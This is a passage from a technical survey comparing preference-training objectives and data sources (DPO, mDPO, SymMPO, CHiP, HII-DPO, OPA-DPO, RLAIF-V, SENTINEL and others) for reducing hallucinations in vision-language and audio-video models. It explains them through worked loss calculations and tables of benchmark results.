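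| **Multimodal evidence** | Many studies, but few comparisons with DPO on equal terms | By far the most studies, over many datasets | Hallucination tests by Amirloo and colleagues and by Ouali and colleagues; X-ray reports | Hallucination tests by Ouali and colleagues and by Shu and colleagues; X-ray reports |

Only a few of the measured differences between objectives are large enough to take seriously. The strongest is that DPO exploited length far more than KTO on the X-ray reports. KTO's lower rate of false object mentions in LLaVA-MoD is the largest gap on a hallucination test, but it depends on an unusual reference model. IPO's better MM-Vet score is plausible and has some support from theory, though DPO got nearly the same score with fewer pairs. The differences between DPO, IPO and SLiC on POPE and MMHal-Bench, and between DPO, IPO and KTO on AMBER, are no larger than a change of settings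 or a second run might produce.

The most obvious missing experiment is to train one vision-language model with each of the four objectives on the same preferences, repeat each run several times and measure hallucination in free descriptions. These studies also split existing pairs to get data for KTO, so they don't test its main practical advantage, learning from unpaired labels. The RLHF methods in the Apple study, PPO and RLOO, had to rely on a learned reward model. It would be more informative to compare DPO with a recent method such as SCAPO using the same image-checked labels.

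The base models are another limitation. LLaVA 1.6, MobileVLM-v2 and CheXagent all date from 2024 and made many more errors than current models do. Newer models have fewer hallucinations to remove, so each objective's side effects, such as longer answers or lost skills, could matter more in choosing between objectives.

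## Does the training signal depend on the image?

Developers label preference pairs by comparing answers with a photograph, hoping the model will learn to do the same. But none of the four losses requires the model to make that comparison. Each loss depends on how much more or less probable the answers become, so the model can lower it by learning which kind of text people prefer, whatever the image shows.

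In the beach example, suppose training makes the model less likely to mention children in any caption. The two captions can still have log-ratios of +2 and −3, which gives a DPO loss of 0.474, the same as for a model that uses the photograph. The difference appears only when a photograph includes a child, because the model now tends to leave the child out of the caption.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, use Bayes' rule to separate what a model gets from the image from what it expects anyway. For the child on the beach, the odds that the model asserts a child are

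$$\log \frac{p(\text{child} \mid v, q)}{p(\text{no child} \mid v, q)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{p(v \mid \text{child}, q)}{p(v \mid \text{no child}, q)}}_{\text{evidence from the image}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p(\text{child} \mid q)}{p(\text{no child} \mid q)}}_{\text{expectation from the text}}$$

Preference training can lower the sum by reducing either term, but only reducing the first helps the model tell photographs with a child from photographs without one.

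### Training without the images

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested whether DPO needs the images at all. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, then repeated the run with every image removed. DPO with images raised the MMHal-Bench rating from 2.11 to 2.28, and the run without images scored about the same or slightly higher. They call the result an unconditional preference, meaning a preference for one answer over another regardless of the image.

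The two runs may have ended up alike because neither improved the model much. DPO with images gained only 0.17 points on a test of 96 questions, and the share of answers with a hallucination fell only from 58% to 56%.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *V-DPO* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more probability a model assigns to an accurate answer than to a hallucinated one, with and without the image. Before preference training, the differences had distributions of the same shape in both cases, which suggests that which answer the model favoured depended largely on the text. The Apple reward model that apparently learned to recognise GPT-4V's edits was also using a cue in the text.

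### mDPO: an image pair and an anchor

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. To write them down, let $h_v(y)$ be the log-ratio of answer $y$ when the input contains image $v$. The first new term keeps the chosen answer and changes the image, from the original $v$ to a degraded version $v'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_v(y_w) - h_{v'}(y_w)\,]\big)$$

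To lower this term, the policy must make the true caption more probable with the real photograph than with the degraded one, relative to the reference model. The second term, the anchor, pushes the chosen answer's implicit reward above a threshold $\delta$, which is zero by default:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h_v(y_w) - \delta\big)$$

The anchor term in mDPO is the first half of the BCO loss used in MPO, with a fixed threshold instead of a moving average. The full mDPO loss is the unweighted sum of the DPO, image and anchor terms.

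Three policies show what each term adds. The first ignores the image, the second uses it, and the third, from the DPO example, makes both captions less likely. $\beta$ is again 0.1.

| Policy | True caption, photograph | False caption, photograph | True caption, degraded image | DPO loss | Image loss | Anchor loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image | +2 | −3 | +2 | 0.474 | 0.693 | 0.598 | 1.765 |
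| Uses the image | +2 | −3 | −2 | 0.474 | 0.513 | 0.598 | 1.585 |
| Lowers both captions | −4 | −20 | −4 | 0.184 | 0.693 | 0.913 | 1.790 |

DPO's loss is the same for the first two policies and lowest for the third. With all three of mDPO's terms, the policy that uses the image has the lowest total loss. mDPO therefore rewards using the image, but two of its terms still reward learning from the text alone.

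Wang and colleagues trained Bunny with each combination of terms on the same 10,000 pairs:

| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHal-Bench rating (0–6) | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
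| mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image term raises the rating more than the anchor does, and the two together raise it by more than the sum of their separate gains. One possible reason is that, without the anchor, the policy can satisfy the image term even while making the true caption less likely with both images, as long as its likelihood falls further with the degraded one.

About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from one type of question, which makes a false assumption about the image. The average rating on these questions was 4.17 with mDPO and 1.50 with DPO. Their text points to the wrong answer, so the gain is consistent with the model having begun to check the image. But there are only 12 of these questions, and Wang and colleagues tested just two models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.7% to 35.7%, compared with 49.0%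 for DPO. On MMHal-Bench, its hallucination rate of 54% was only three points below the untrained model's.

### The partition functions that do not cancel

The image term looks like DPO with the image and the answer swapped. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that it doesn't follow from DPO's derivation. There, an answer's reward is $\beta\,h_v(y) + \beta \log Z(v, q)$, and the partition function $Z$ cancels because both answers are about the same photograph. The image term compares one answer across two photographs, each with its own $Z$:

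$$r(v, q, y_w) - r(v', q, y_w) = \underbrace{\beta\,[\,h_v(y_w) - h_{v'}(y_w)\,]}_{u} + \underbrace{\beta \log Z(v, q) - \beta \log Z(v', q)}_{c}$$

mDPO keeps $u$ and drops $c$, which nobody can compute in practice.

Omitting $c$ changes only the size of the gradient on a given example, not its direction. $Z$ depends on the reward and the reference model, so $c$ stays constant while the policy trains. The exact gradient is therefore $-\sigma(-(u + c))\,\nabla_\theta u$, while mDPO's is $-\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u$. For the policy in the table that uses the image, $u$ is 0.4 and mDPO's weight is 0.40. If $c$ were 2, the correct weight would be 0.08, and if it were −2, the weight would be 0.83. Liu and colleagues argue that by treating $c$ as zero everywhere, mDPO gives too much weight to some images and too little to others.

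A more basic difficulty is that preferences between answers to one question about one photograph determine the reward only up to an added amount that depends on the photograph and question. They therefore can't show whether a caption deserves a higher reward with one photograph than with another. One could choose these amounts so that every $Z$ equals 1 and $c$ disappears, but the answer pairs would offer no evidence for that choice. The image term is best seen as a sensible heuristic, like POVID's combined loss.

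### SymMPO: two images, each with its own answer

Liu and colleagues' alternative, SymMPO, gives the second image a correct answer of its own. Let $v^*$ be a similar photograph and $y^*$ the right answer for it. Each answer then serves as the rejected one for the other's image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_v(y_w) - h_v(y^*)\,]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_{v^*}(y^*) - h_{v^*}(y_w)\,]\big)$$

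Both comparisons hold the image fixed, so the partition functions cancel as they do in DPO.

Because of the symmetry, a policy also can't get its loss below the starting value through textual shortcuts, without using the images. Suppose the second photograph shows a dog and a child on a beach, so the caption with the child is now true. A policy that ignores the images has the same log-ratios for both photographs. If its margin is +5 on the first, it is −5 on the second, and the loss is $0.474 + 0.974 = 1.448$, which is higher than the 1.386 it had before training. A policy that reaches a margin of 5 on both photographs has a loss of 0.948.

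To build the data, Liu and colleagues took 21,400 pairs of images and prompts and used CLIP to match each image with its nearest neighbour in the collection. A larger vision-language model captioned the images. A text model then compared LLaVA-1.5's own answers with the captions, writing a good answer from the claims that agreed and a bad one from those that didn't. The full loss combines the symmetric term with ordinary DPO, mDPO's anchor for both images and a small penalty when the two margins differ. They trained DPO and mDPO on the same data:

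| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | AMBER, accuracy on yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 56.2% | 71.8% |
| DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% |

SymMPO does better than mDPO on every measure here, though its lead on Object HalBench is negligible. More surprisingly, plain DPO has the fewest hallucinated descriptions by a clear margin. The 13-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their captions, which lack fine visual detail and so add noise to the pairs. But that doesn't explain DPO's lead, because its pairs were built on the same captions.

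Another explanation is that a model can reduce hallucinated objects in its descriptions by naming fewer objects, which it can learn without looking at any image. Naming fewer objects would not help it answer yes/no questions about what is present, which fits the finding that DPO left accuracy on those questions unchanged. The comparison doesn't report how many real objects the descriptions mention, which would show whether this explanation is right.

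The symmetric term does not account for most of the gain on AMBER either. Without it, accuracy there was still 81.7%, although the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose to 50.0%. Removing the anchor did more harm on both tests, lowering accuracy to 79.5% and raising the hallucination rate to 59.4%.

### How different the second image should be

All of these methods need a second image, and its quality matters a great deal. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, compared five ways of making one. CHiP combines mDPO's image term with DPO and two further text terms, one that gives changed phrases more weight, as RLHF-V does, and one that works token by token. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on 5,000 of RLHF-V's pairs:

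| Second image in CHiP | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No image term | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| Original with heavy noise | 4.9% | 39.6% |
| Random crop | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Original rotated by 10 to 80 degrees | 7.8% | 43.8% |
| Black image | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Random image from the training set | 10.9% | 41.7% |

On Object HalBench, using a black or random image as the contrast was no better than leaving the image term out. In Wang and colleagues' results for Bunny, 40.7% of descriptions contained a hallucination with a random image, against 40.3% without the image term. Using a crop in the range they label 0–20% lowered the rate to 27.0%, though it is unclear from the paper whether the range refers to the share of the image kept or removed.

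The likely reason is that the model learns little from an easy contrast. It needs only the gist of the scene to tell a beach from a kitchen or a black rectangle. A noisy or cropped image of a beach still looks like a beach, so the model has to rely on finer details. Too small a change is also useless, because the caption then fits both images equally well. Fu and colleagues got their best results with 500 steps of noise and worse results with fewer or more.

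The image term accounts for only part of CHiP's improvement. With plain DPO, 11.0% of descriptions contained a hallucination. Adding only the image term lowered this to 9.8%, adding only the two text terms lowered it to 9.2%, and adding all three lowered it to 4.9%. As in mDPO, the image term works much better when combined with other terms. On AMBER, CHiP also reduced the share of objects in the image that the model mentions, from 61.0% to 57.8%. Fu and colleagues found that the model tends to omit objects it is unsure about.

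SymMPO, by contrast, requires a second image that has a correct answer. Liu and colleagues found that it beat mDPO with similar, noisy, cropped and synthetic images, but not with black ones, which contain nothing meaningful to describe.

V-DPO edits the image with a generative model, replacing an important element and leaving the rest. Xie and colleagues combine these image pairs with a change to the training goal, based on a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance. It favours answers that the image makes more likely:

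$$\hat\pi(y \mid v, q) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid q)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid v, q)}{\pi(y \mid q)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

If a caption is three times as probable with the photograph as without it, setting $\gamma$ to 2 multiplies its text-only probability by nine instead of three, before normalisation. Xie and colleagues report that V-DPO does especially well with image pairs.

Several other methods compare images differently. EMPO edits entities in the image, LPOI ranks a list of images instead of comparing two, and JoMPO pairs images that are already similar. POVID and MPO also weaken or remove visual evidence, but they do so to produce rejected answers. POVID adds noise to the image, and MPO generates the end of the answer without it.

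### HII-DPO: remove the object the model expects

Yang and colleagues look for images that lack an object the model predicts. They use an object detector to find an object in a photograph, mask it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds it. The model in training then describes the edited image ten times. If at least five descriptions still mention the missing object, the researchers keep the image as a "hallucination-inducing image". A typical example is a bathroom with the sink masked.

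The main method, HII-DPO, then applies ordinary DPO to these images. The model describes each image sentence by sentence, and the detector checks each object mentioned. Each preference pair contains two continuations of the same text, one accurate and one with an invented object.

To test the result, Yang and colleagues collected about 800 edited images that had misled several models. The table shows how often descriptions mention the masked object and how often models answer yes when asked about it directly. SENTINEL is an earlier method that also uses sentence-level pairs.

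| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | Masked object, mentioned in descriptions | Masked object, "yes" when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7% | 68.6% | 52.2% |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 38.8% | 38.3% |
| HII-DPO pipeline, random objects masked | 9.3% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| HII-DPO | 4.0% | 18.8% | 28.1% |
| SENTINEL with an image term | 1.5% | 8.6% | 13.5% |

On Object HalBench, SENTINEL and random masking remove most hallucinations without specially chosen images. The choice of images matters more on the edited photographs, where HII-DPO halves the rate of mentions.

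But HII-DPO does not guarantee that the model learns to use the image. All its training images lack the object the model might hallucinate, so a model could lower the loss by no longer mentioning sinks in bathrooms, for example. Such a model would also get a perfect score on the masked-object test, where the right answer is always no. Accuracy on general questions about images barely fell (from 78.5% to 77.8% on VQAv2), so the model probably hasn't stopped reporting such objects altogether. A more direct check would be to ask the same questions about the original photographs, where the sink is present.

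The method in the last row of the table uses the edited images differently. Yang and colleagues added an image term like mDPO's to SENTINEL's training, with the original photograph as the better image and the edited one as the worse. The policy has to distinguish the two versions, so just avoiding the word "sink" doesn't help. This method produced by far the lowest hallucination rates, but it scored 1.4 points lower than SENTINEL alone on VQAv2 and 1.3 points lower on ScienceQA, a set of science questions.

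Yang and colleagues trace this drawback to a flaw in the image term. Removing the dog from the beach photograph makes "A dog runs along a beach" false, but the beach is still there. The image term lowers the probability of the whole caption given the edited image, including the part that is still true. They suggest that this makes models more reluctant to give details and weakens useful background knowledge. In their tests, mDPO scored 47.3% on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in images, against 58.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B without preference fine-tuning. SymMPO avoids this problem in principle, because it supplies the correct description of the second image.

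Newer models have the same weakness in descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned the masked object in 47.0% of its descriptions but said yes to only 3.6% of direct questions. The gap is partly due to Yang and colleagues selecting the images for errors in descriptions. After HII-DPO, the model mentioned the object in 17.4% of descriptions, and its MM-Vet score fell from 72.0 to 69.8.

### Sound and video

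Models that take both sound and video can also report something in one input because it appears in the other. If the audio contains a bark, a model may report a dog that is not in the picture. If the video shows a dog, it may report barking on a silent recording. *OmniDPO*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, extends DPO to such models with preference pairs for each kind of input.

Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026), in *MoD-DPO*, start from the goal that a question about the picture should get the same answer when the sound changes and a different one when the picture does. They add two terms to the KL-regularised objective. One penalises the policy if corrupting the irrelevant input changes its answers, and the other rewards it if corrupting the relevant input does. Let $D(a, v)$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, given audio $a$ and video $v$. For a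 question about the video, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\tau D(a, v) - \beta D_{\text{ref}}(a, v) - \beta_{\text{inv}} D(a', v) + \beta_{\text{sens}} D(a, v')\big), \qquad \tau = \beta + \beta_{\text{inv}} - \beta_{\text{sens}}$$

where $a'$ and $v'$ are the corrupted inputs. Questions about the audio swap the two roles. Both answers share the same inputs, so the normalising terms cancel and SymMPO's objection doesn't apply.

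During an update, Chaubey and colleagues treat the two terms with corrupted inputs as constants. Each pair's gradient therefore points in the same direction as in DPO, and the new terms only change the pair's weight. Suppose $\beta_{\text{sens}}$ is 0.05, as in the experiments, and the other terms sum to zero. A pair then gets a weight of 0.62 if the policy favours the wrong answer by 10 when the video is corrupted, and 0.38 if it favours the right answer by 10. Training thus gives more weight to questions for which the video makes a difference.

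The training data has the same purpose. For a question about the picture, the rejected answer draws on the soundtrack, and many clips combine sound and video from different recordings. The 18,112 pairs cover 10,854 videos. Accuracy on AVHBench, a test of such confusions, was as follows:

| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Questions about the video | Questions about the audio | Whether audio and video match |
|---|---|---|---|
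| Original | 84.2% | 77.4% | 54.7% |
| DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 59.3% |
| OmniDPO | 85.3% | 80.8% | 61.5% |
| MoD-DPO | 87.7% | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| MoD-DPO with a penalty on text-only answers | 88.2% | 83.4% | 69.7% |

MoD-DPO trained for one pass through the data, while the other methods trained for four to account for MoD-DPO's additional computation. MoD-DPO leads by the most on the matching task and by about two points on the others.

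The penalty in the last row is meant to counter answers that are likely from the text alone. It uses a frozen model, so it can at most change the weight of each pair. On CMM, a second test, Chaubey and colleagues measured resistance to hallucinations from language expectations. The original model scored 83.2%, compared with 84.1% with DPO and 83.8% with the penalty, so there is little sign that the penalty fixed the problem it was designed for.

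The corruption again had to be strong to make much difference. With 10 steps of noise, average accuracy on AVHBench was 72.7%, barely above the original model's 72.1%, while 500 steps gave 80.4%. Unlike in CHiP, pure random noise did almost as well as the best of these, at 79.9%.

### RLHF, IPO and KTO

mDPO, SymMPO, CHiP, V-DPO, HII-DPO and MoD-DPO all modify DPO or its data, and Wang and colleagues ran their test without images only on DPO. For the other objectives, most of the case rests on the form of the loss.

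A reward model for RLHF trains on the same kind of loss as DPO, so it can learn to score wording alone and train the policy to favor that wording regardless of the image. Rule-based rewards can have the same problem. In the closest RLHF counterpart to mDPO's test, Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO still improved accuracy on geometry problems with blank images. A reward like SCAPO's, which checks each caption against labels for its own photograph, gives the same caption different scores for different images. A policy that ignores the image can still raise that reward by sticking to common objects, but only up to a point.

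A policy trained with IPO may be slightly more likely to ignore the image than one trained with DPO, because the IPO loss gives it no further incentive to use the image once wording alone produces the target margin. Adding an image term would also be awkward, because IPO needs a numerical target, and its derivation provides one only for two answers to the same input.

KTO's reference point partly protects against training that ignores the image, because making all captions more likely doesn't lower the loss. But a policy can still lower its loss, without changing the reference point, by making good wording more likely and bad wording less likely regardless of the image.

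KTO allows a simple remedy through the data because its labels apply to single answers. Developers can label "A dog and a child run along a beach" bad for one photograph and good for another. With equal weights and the same reference point, if a policy gives the caption the same log-ratio for both photographs, the two losses add up to 1 whatever that log-ratio is. Ignoring the image therefore cannot lower the KTO loss on such data.

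## Must the training answers come from the model itself?

PPO and GRPO train the model on answers it has just generated. DPO, IPO and KTO usually use a fixed set of answers, many of them from people or stronger models. Some researchers think this difference matters more than the choice of objective, while others report good results with answers the model would never have produced.

The dispute is partly about what "on-policy" means. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), a text-only study, calls preference pairs on-policy if the policy or a recent version of it generated them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) counts any answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, whoever wrote it. Under this looser definition, a developer can turn an expert's answer into on-policy data by first training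 the model to write like the expert.

### Why an expert's answer may be hard to learn

Yang and colleagues' argument rests on the KL penalty, which grows when the policy often gives an answer that the reference model almost never gives. Suppose an expert's caption earns a reward of 1, all other captions earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table shows what happens if the policy raises the caption's probability to 50%:

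| Caption's probability under the reference model | Gain in expected reward | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| One in a billion | 0.50 | 0.97 |

In the second case the penalty exceeds the gain, so the best policy would write the expert's caption about 0.002% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% in the first case. As the reference probability approaches zero, the penalty for using the caption approaches infinity. Yang and colleagues conclude that a policy with this objective can never learn such an answer.

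DPO's gradient has an effect similar to the penalty's, although DPO doesn't compute the penalty during training. Suppose a long expert description starts with a probability of $10^{-40}$, and training raises its log-ratio to 50 while the rejected answer's stays at zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient's weight on the pair is then below 1% of its maximum. The description is $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as probable as before, but its probability is still only about $5 \times 10^{-19}$. IPO stops even sooner, when the margin between the two log-ratios reaches 5 for $\tau = 0.1$.

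"Never" is too strong, however, because a language model gives every answer some probability, so the penalty is always finite. Long answers are also improbable whoever writes them. If a model gives each word of its own 100-word description a probability of 50%, the whole description has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The relevant quantity is how much less likely the expert's answer is than the model's own. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) also overstates the gradient problem by describing the implicit reward as going to infinity for very unlikely answers, because the log-ratio starts at zero however unlikely the answer is.

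More importantly, the model has to stop inventing the child, and the rejected answer can teach it to do so. It doesn't have to reproduce the expert's wording.

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* adds an argument about single words. Suppose the model is about to write "A dog chases a child", the expert's answer has "wave" in place of "child", and "gull" would also be true. The paper proves that an update on the expert's word can't reduce the lead of "child" over "gull", so the hallucination stays more likely than every true word except perhaps the expert's. The proof covers only the effect of making the expert's word more likely. If the rejected answer is the model's own, DPO also directly lowers the probability of "child".

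### OPA-DPO: move the model towards the corrections first

Yang and colleagues' method, on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), has four steps:

1. The model answers 4,800 prompts about images from RLAIF-V's dataset.
2. GPT-4V rates each sentence for hallucination and corrects the false ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the corrected answers and on the dataset's own preferred answers.
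4. Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the new reference model. Both kinds of good answer are paired with the model's original one.

The third step works because supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty. Fine-tuning on 200 heavily corrected answers gave the model an average KL divergence of 0.276 per token from its starting point, compared with 0.039 after preference training without supervised fine-tuning. Using the fine-tuned model as the reference then removes the penalty for the change that fine-tuning already made.

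The preference loss gives more weight to the sentences that GPT-4V marked as false, and includes mDPO's image and anchor terms. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Training | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, present objects mentioned | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Supervised step only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
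| Preference step only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
| RLAIF-V, 16,000 examples | 16.2% | 50.4% | 16.0% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that adding the supervised step roughly halves the hallucination rate. But on AMBER, each step alone lowers the rate by about 12 points and the two together lower it by 23. Because the combined drop is about the sum of the separate ones, it is little evidence that the supervised step makes the preference step more effective. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model support their explanation better. The supervised step alone lowered its AMBER rate by 10 points, the preference step alone by 4, and the two together by 19.

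Yang and colleagues also found that preference training alone hardly changed the average log-probability of GPT-4V's corrected answers, as the theory predicts. The same training still cut the AMBER hallucination rate by a third, so a model can hallucinate less without learning to write the corrections.

OPA-DPO's lead over RLAIF-V also needs qualifying, because OPA-DPO hallucinated more often on MMHal-Bench, in 45% of answers compared with 38%. Its 4,800 examples included preferred answers that RLAIF-V's pipeline had already selected, so the saving in data is smaller than it appears. The loss function also contributed to OPA-DPO's results, since removing the image term raised the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image from 2.2% to 5.1%, and 15.7% of descriptions became stuck in repetition.

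### RLAIF-V: check the model's own answers claim by claim

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes both answers in each pair from the model itself. The model answers the same prompt several times with different random seeds, so the answers share a style and differ mainly in content. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and turns them into yes/no questions. An open vision-language model then answers the questions from the image.

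For the false beach caption, the questions might be "Is there a dog?", "Is there a child?" and "Are they running along a beach?". Each answer loses one point for every claim the checker marks as false, and the higher-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The researchers also balance the lengths of chosen and rejected answers to within one word on average. Training runs for four rounds. After DPO on pairs from 4,000 prompts, the updated model writes new answers for the next round.

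With LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the checker, hallucinations appeared in 10.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions on Object HalBench, down from 54.5% and below the checker's own 12.6%. When people checked 146 answers for errors of any kind, the share with an error fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, served as its own checker, and its error rate on the human check fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V. A model can evidently detect some of its own errors when it considers one claim at a time.

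Yang and colleagues point out, however, that both answers may contain the same hallucination. If every sampled caption mentions the child, the model can't learn from these pairs to leave the child out.

### SENTINEL: build the pair where the first error appears

RLAIF-V compares whole answers, but one hallucination can lead to others later in the same answer. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, found that removing hallucinated objects from the second sentence of a description made hallucinated objects less likely in later sentences. Their method, SENTINEL, therefore builds its preference pairs one sentence at a time.

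Suppose the description so far is "A dog runs along a beach." The model writes several possible next sentences, and two object detectors look for every object the sentences mention. A sentence such as "A child follows the dog" becomes a rejected answer if neither detector finds a child. A sentence whose objects both detectors find can become the chosen answer, preferably one that mentions something already in the description. SENTINEL ignores objects on which the detectors disagree. It then adds the accurate sentence to the description and repeats the process, so each new pair follows text without detected errors. The DPO loss covers only the two competing sentences.

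With 8,600 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate fell from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 14.6% on AMBER. Accuracy on general questions about images (VQAv2) stayed almost the same, at 78.4%. The method also reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Object HalBench rate from 15.0% to 4.7%.

The position of the pairs accounts for part of this. DPO gave a hallucination rate of 10.1% when trained on the same number of pairs of whole descriptions, one with as few hallucinations as possible and the other with as many as possible. When Peng and colleagues kept sentence-level pairs but continued each description from a hallucinated sentence, the rate was 14.3%.

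### Changing only who wrote the answers

These methods differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the dispute, but four papers each include a narrower test. Nam and Jeong (2026) ran one with ViPSy, their method from *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*. ViPSy gives the model being trained a list of objects that a larger model has found in the image. The model being trained then writes eight descriptions, and the larger model picks the best and worst. In the test, stronger models wrote the descriptions instead.

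All four tests used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B. The figures are Object HalBench rates, except for Nam and Jeong's, which average five hallucination measures from Object HalBench and AMBER.

| Study | What replaced the model's own text | Own text | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Chosen answers, by human-corrected ones from RLHF-V | 10.1% | 25.7% |
| *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* | Chosen answers, by the datasets' reference answers | 13.7% | 24.3% |
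| Nam and Jeong | Both answers, by those of three stronger models | 3.7 | 11.2 to 16.0 |
| Peng and colleagues | Wording of both sentences, by GPT-4's paraphrases | 4.3% | 4.8% |

Training on the model's own text gave better results in every comparison, but training on the paraphrases was only slightly worse. Peng and colleagues report that the paraphrased sentences were much less likely under the model than its own. If low probability alone made answers unlearnable, this training should have largely failed. GPT-4 changed the style but kept the content, including the objects that the model had invented, and that seems to have been enough for the training to work. The paraphrases did lower the score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, from 32.6 to 31.3.

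Two tests replaced only the chosen answers, so each pair compared someone else's writing with the model's. Training can then widen the margin by favouring one author's style, as happened with HA-DPO's first dataset. Yu and colleagues suspect such shallow patterns in their own test. They also found that other models, not LLaVA-1.5-7B, wrote the answers that were corrected for RLHF-V's dataset, and that those models tended to fail on different kinds of question.

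Nam and Jeong's test avoids the clash of styles because one model wrote both answers. The most likely explanation for their result is that a stronger model's worst description contains its own mistakes rather than LLaVA-1.5's, so training against them leaves many of LLaVA-1.5's mistakes uncorrected. The KL argument could also explain the result, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

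### Evidence for fixed and outside answers

Some of the strongest counterevidence comes from the same papers, which show that outside corrections can work well, at least when they repair errors that the model made. HSA-DPO, an earlier method, uses a detector trained on GPT-4V's annotations to find hallucinations and a separate model to rewrite the false sentences. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, plain DPO on HSA-DPO's data cut LLaVA-1.5-13B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 46.0% to 6.7%, while HSA-DPO reached 5.3% and SENTINEL 3.3%. In Yang and colleagues' table, HSA-DPO and OPA-DPO are roughly level on AMBER, where 2.1% and 2.4% of the objects they mention are absent from the image. In the HD-DPO experiments, plain DPO on 5,000 of GPT-4V's minimal corrections also removed most invented objects.

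Pairs from one model can also help another. Yu and colleagues trained four other models on answers OmniLMM wrote in its first round. All four hallucinated less, and some improved more than OmniLMM did. Adding fixed data from HA-DPO or RLHF-V to RLAIF-V's own pairs reduced hallucination further. Peng and colleagues combined 6,000 of their SENTINEL pairs with HA-DPO's data. The resulting F1 score on AMBER's yes/no questions was 84.2, compared with 79.3 for SENTINEL alone, but the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was higher, at 8.0%.

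Comparing RLHF-V with SENTINEL is less useful because RLHF-V started from a different, larger model that had also had extra supervised training. The comparison seems to favour human corrections, since RLHF-V reached 12.2% on Object HalBench with 1,400 corrected answers, while SENTINEL was still at 39.0% with 2,000 pairs.

For text, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) argues that outside data is sometimes more effective than the model's own answers, depending on how far the model's alignment has progressed. None of the hallucination studies here includes a comparable test.

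### Meta's stage-wise study

*Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026), from Meta AI, provides a larger-scale case for constructed answers. Xu trained a vision-language model built on Llama 3 70B, first with supervised fine-tuning on a large general dataset, then with DPO on roughly 50,000 to 120,000 pairs about harder cases such as spatial relations, barely legible text and questions with false premises.

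The chosen answers are detailed and accurate, and the rejected ones are nearly identical but contain a plausible error. For example, a question might ask about the car in a photograph of a garage with no car. The chosen answer points out that there is no car, while the rejected answer responds as if there were one. Xu also lengthened many chosen answers and paired them with similarly detailed false ones, so that training would reward accuracy rather than length.

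Three AI judges compared the model's answers before and after training on about 839 cases:

| Judge | Earlier model preferred | Trained model preferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.7% | 32.9% | 8.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 37.7% | 7.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.6% | 37.8% | 6.2 points |

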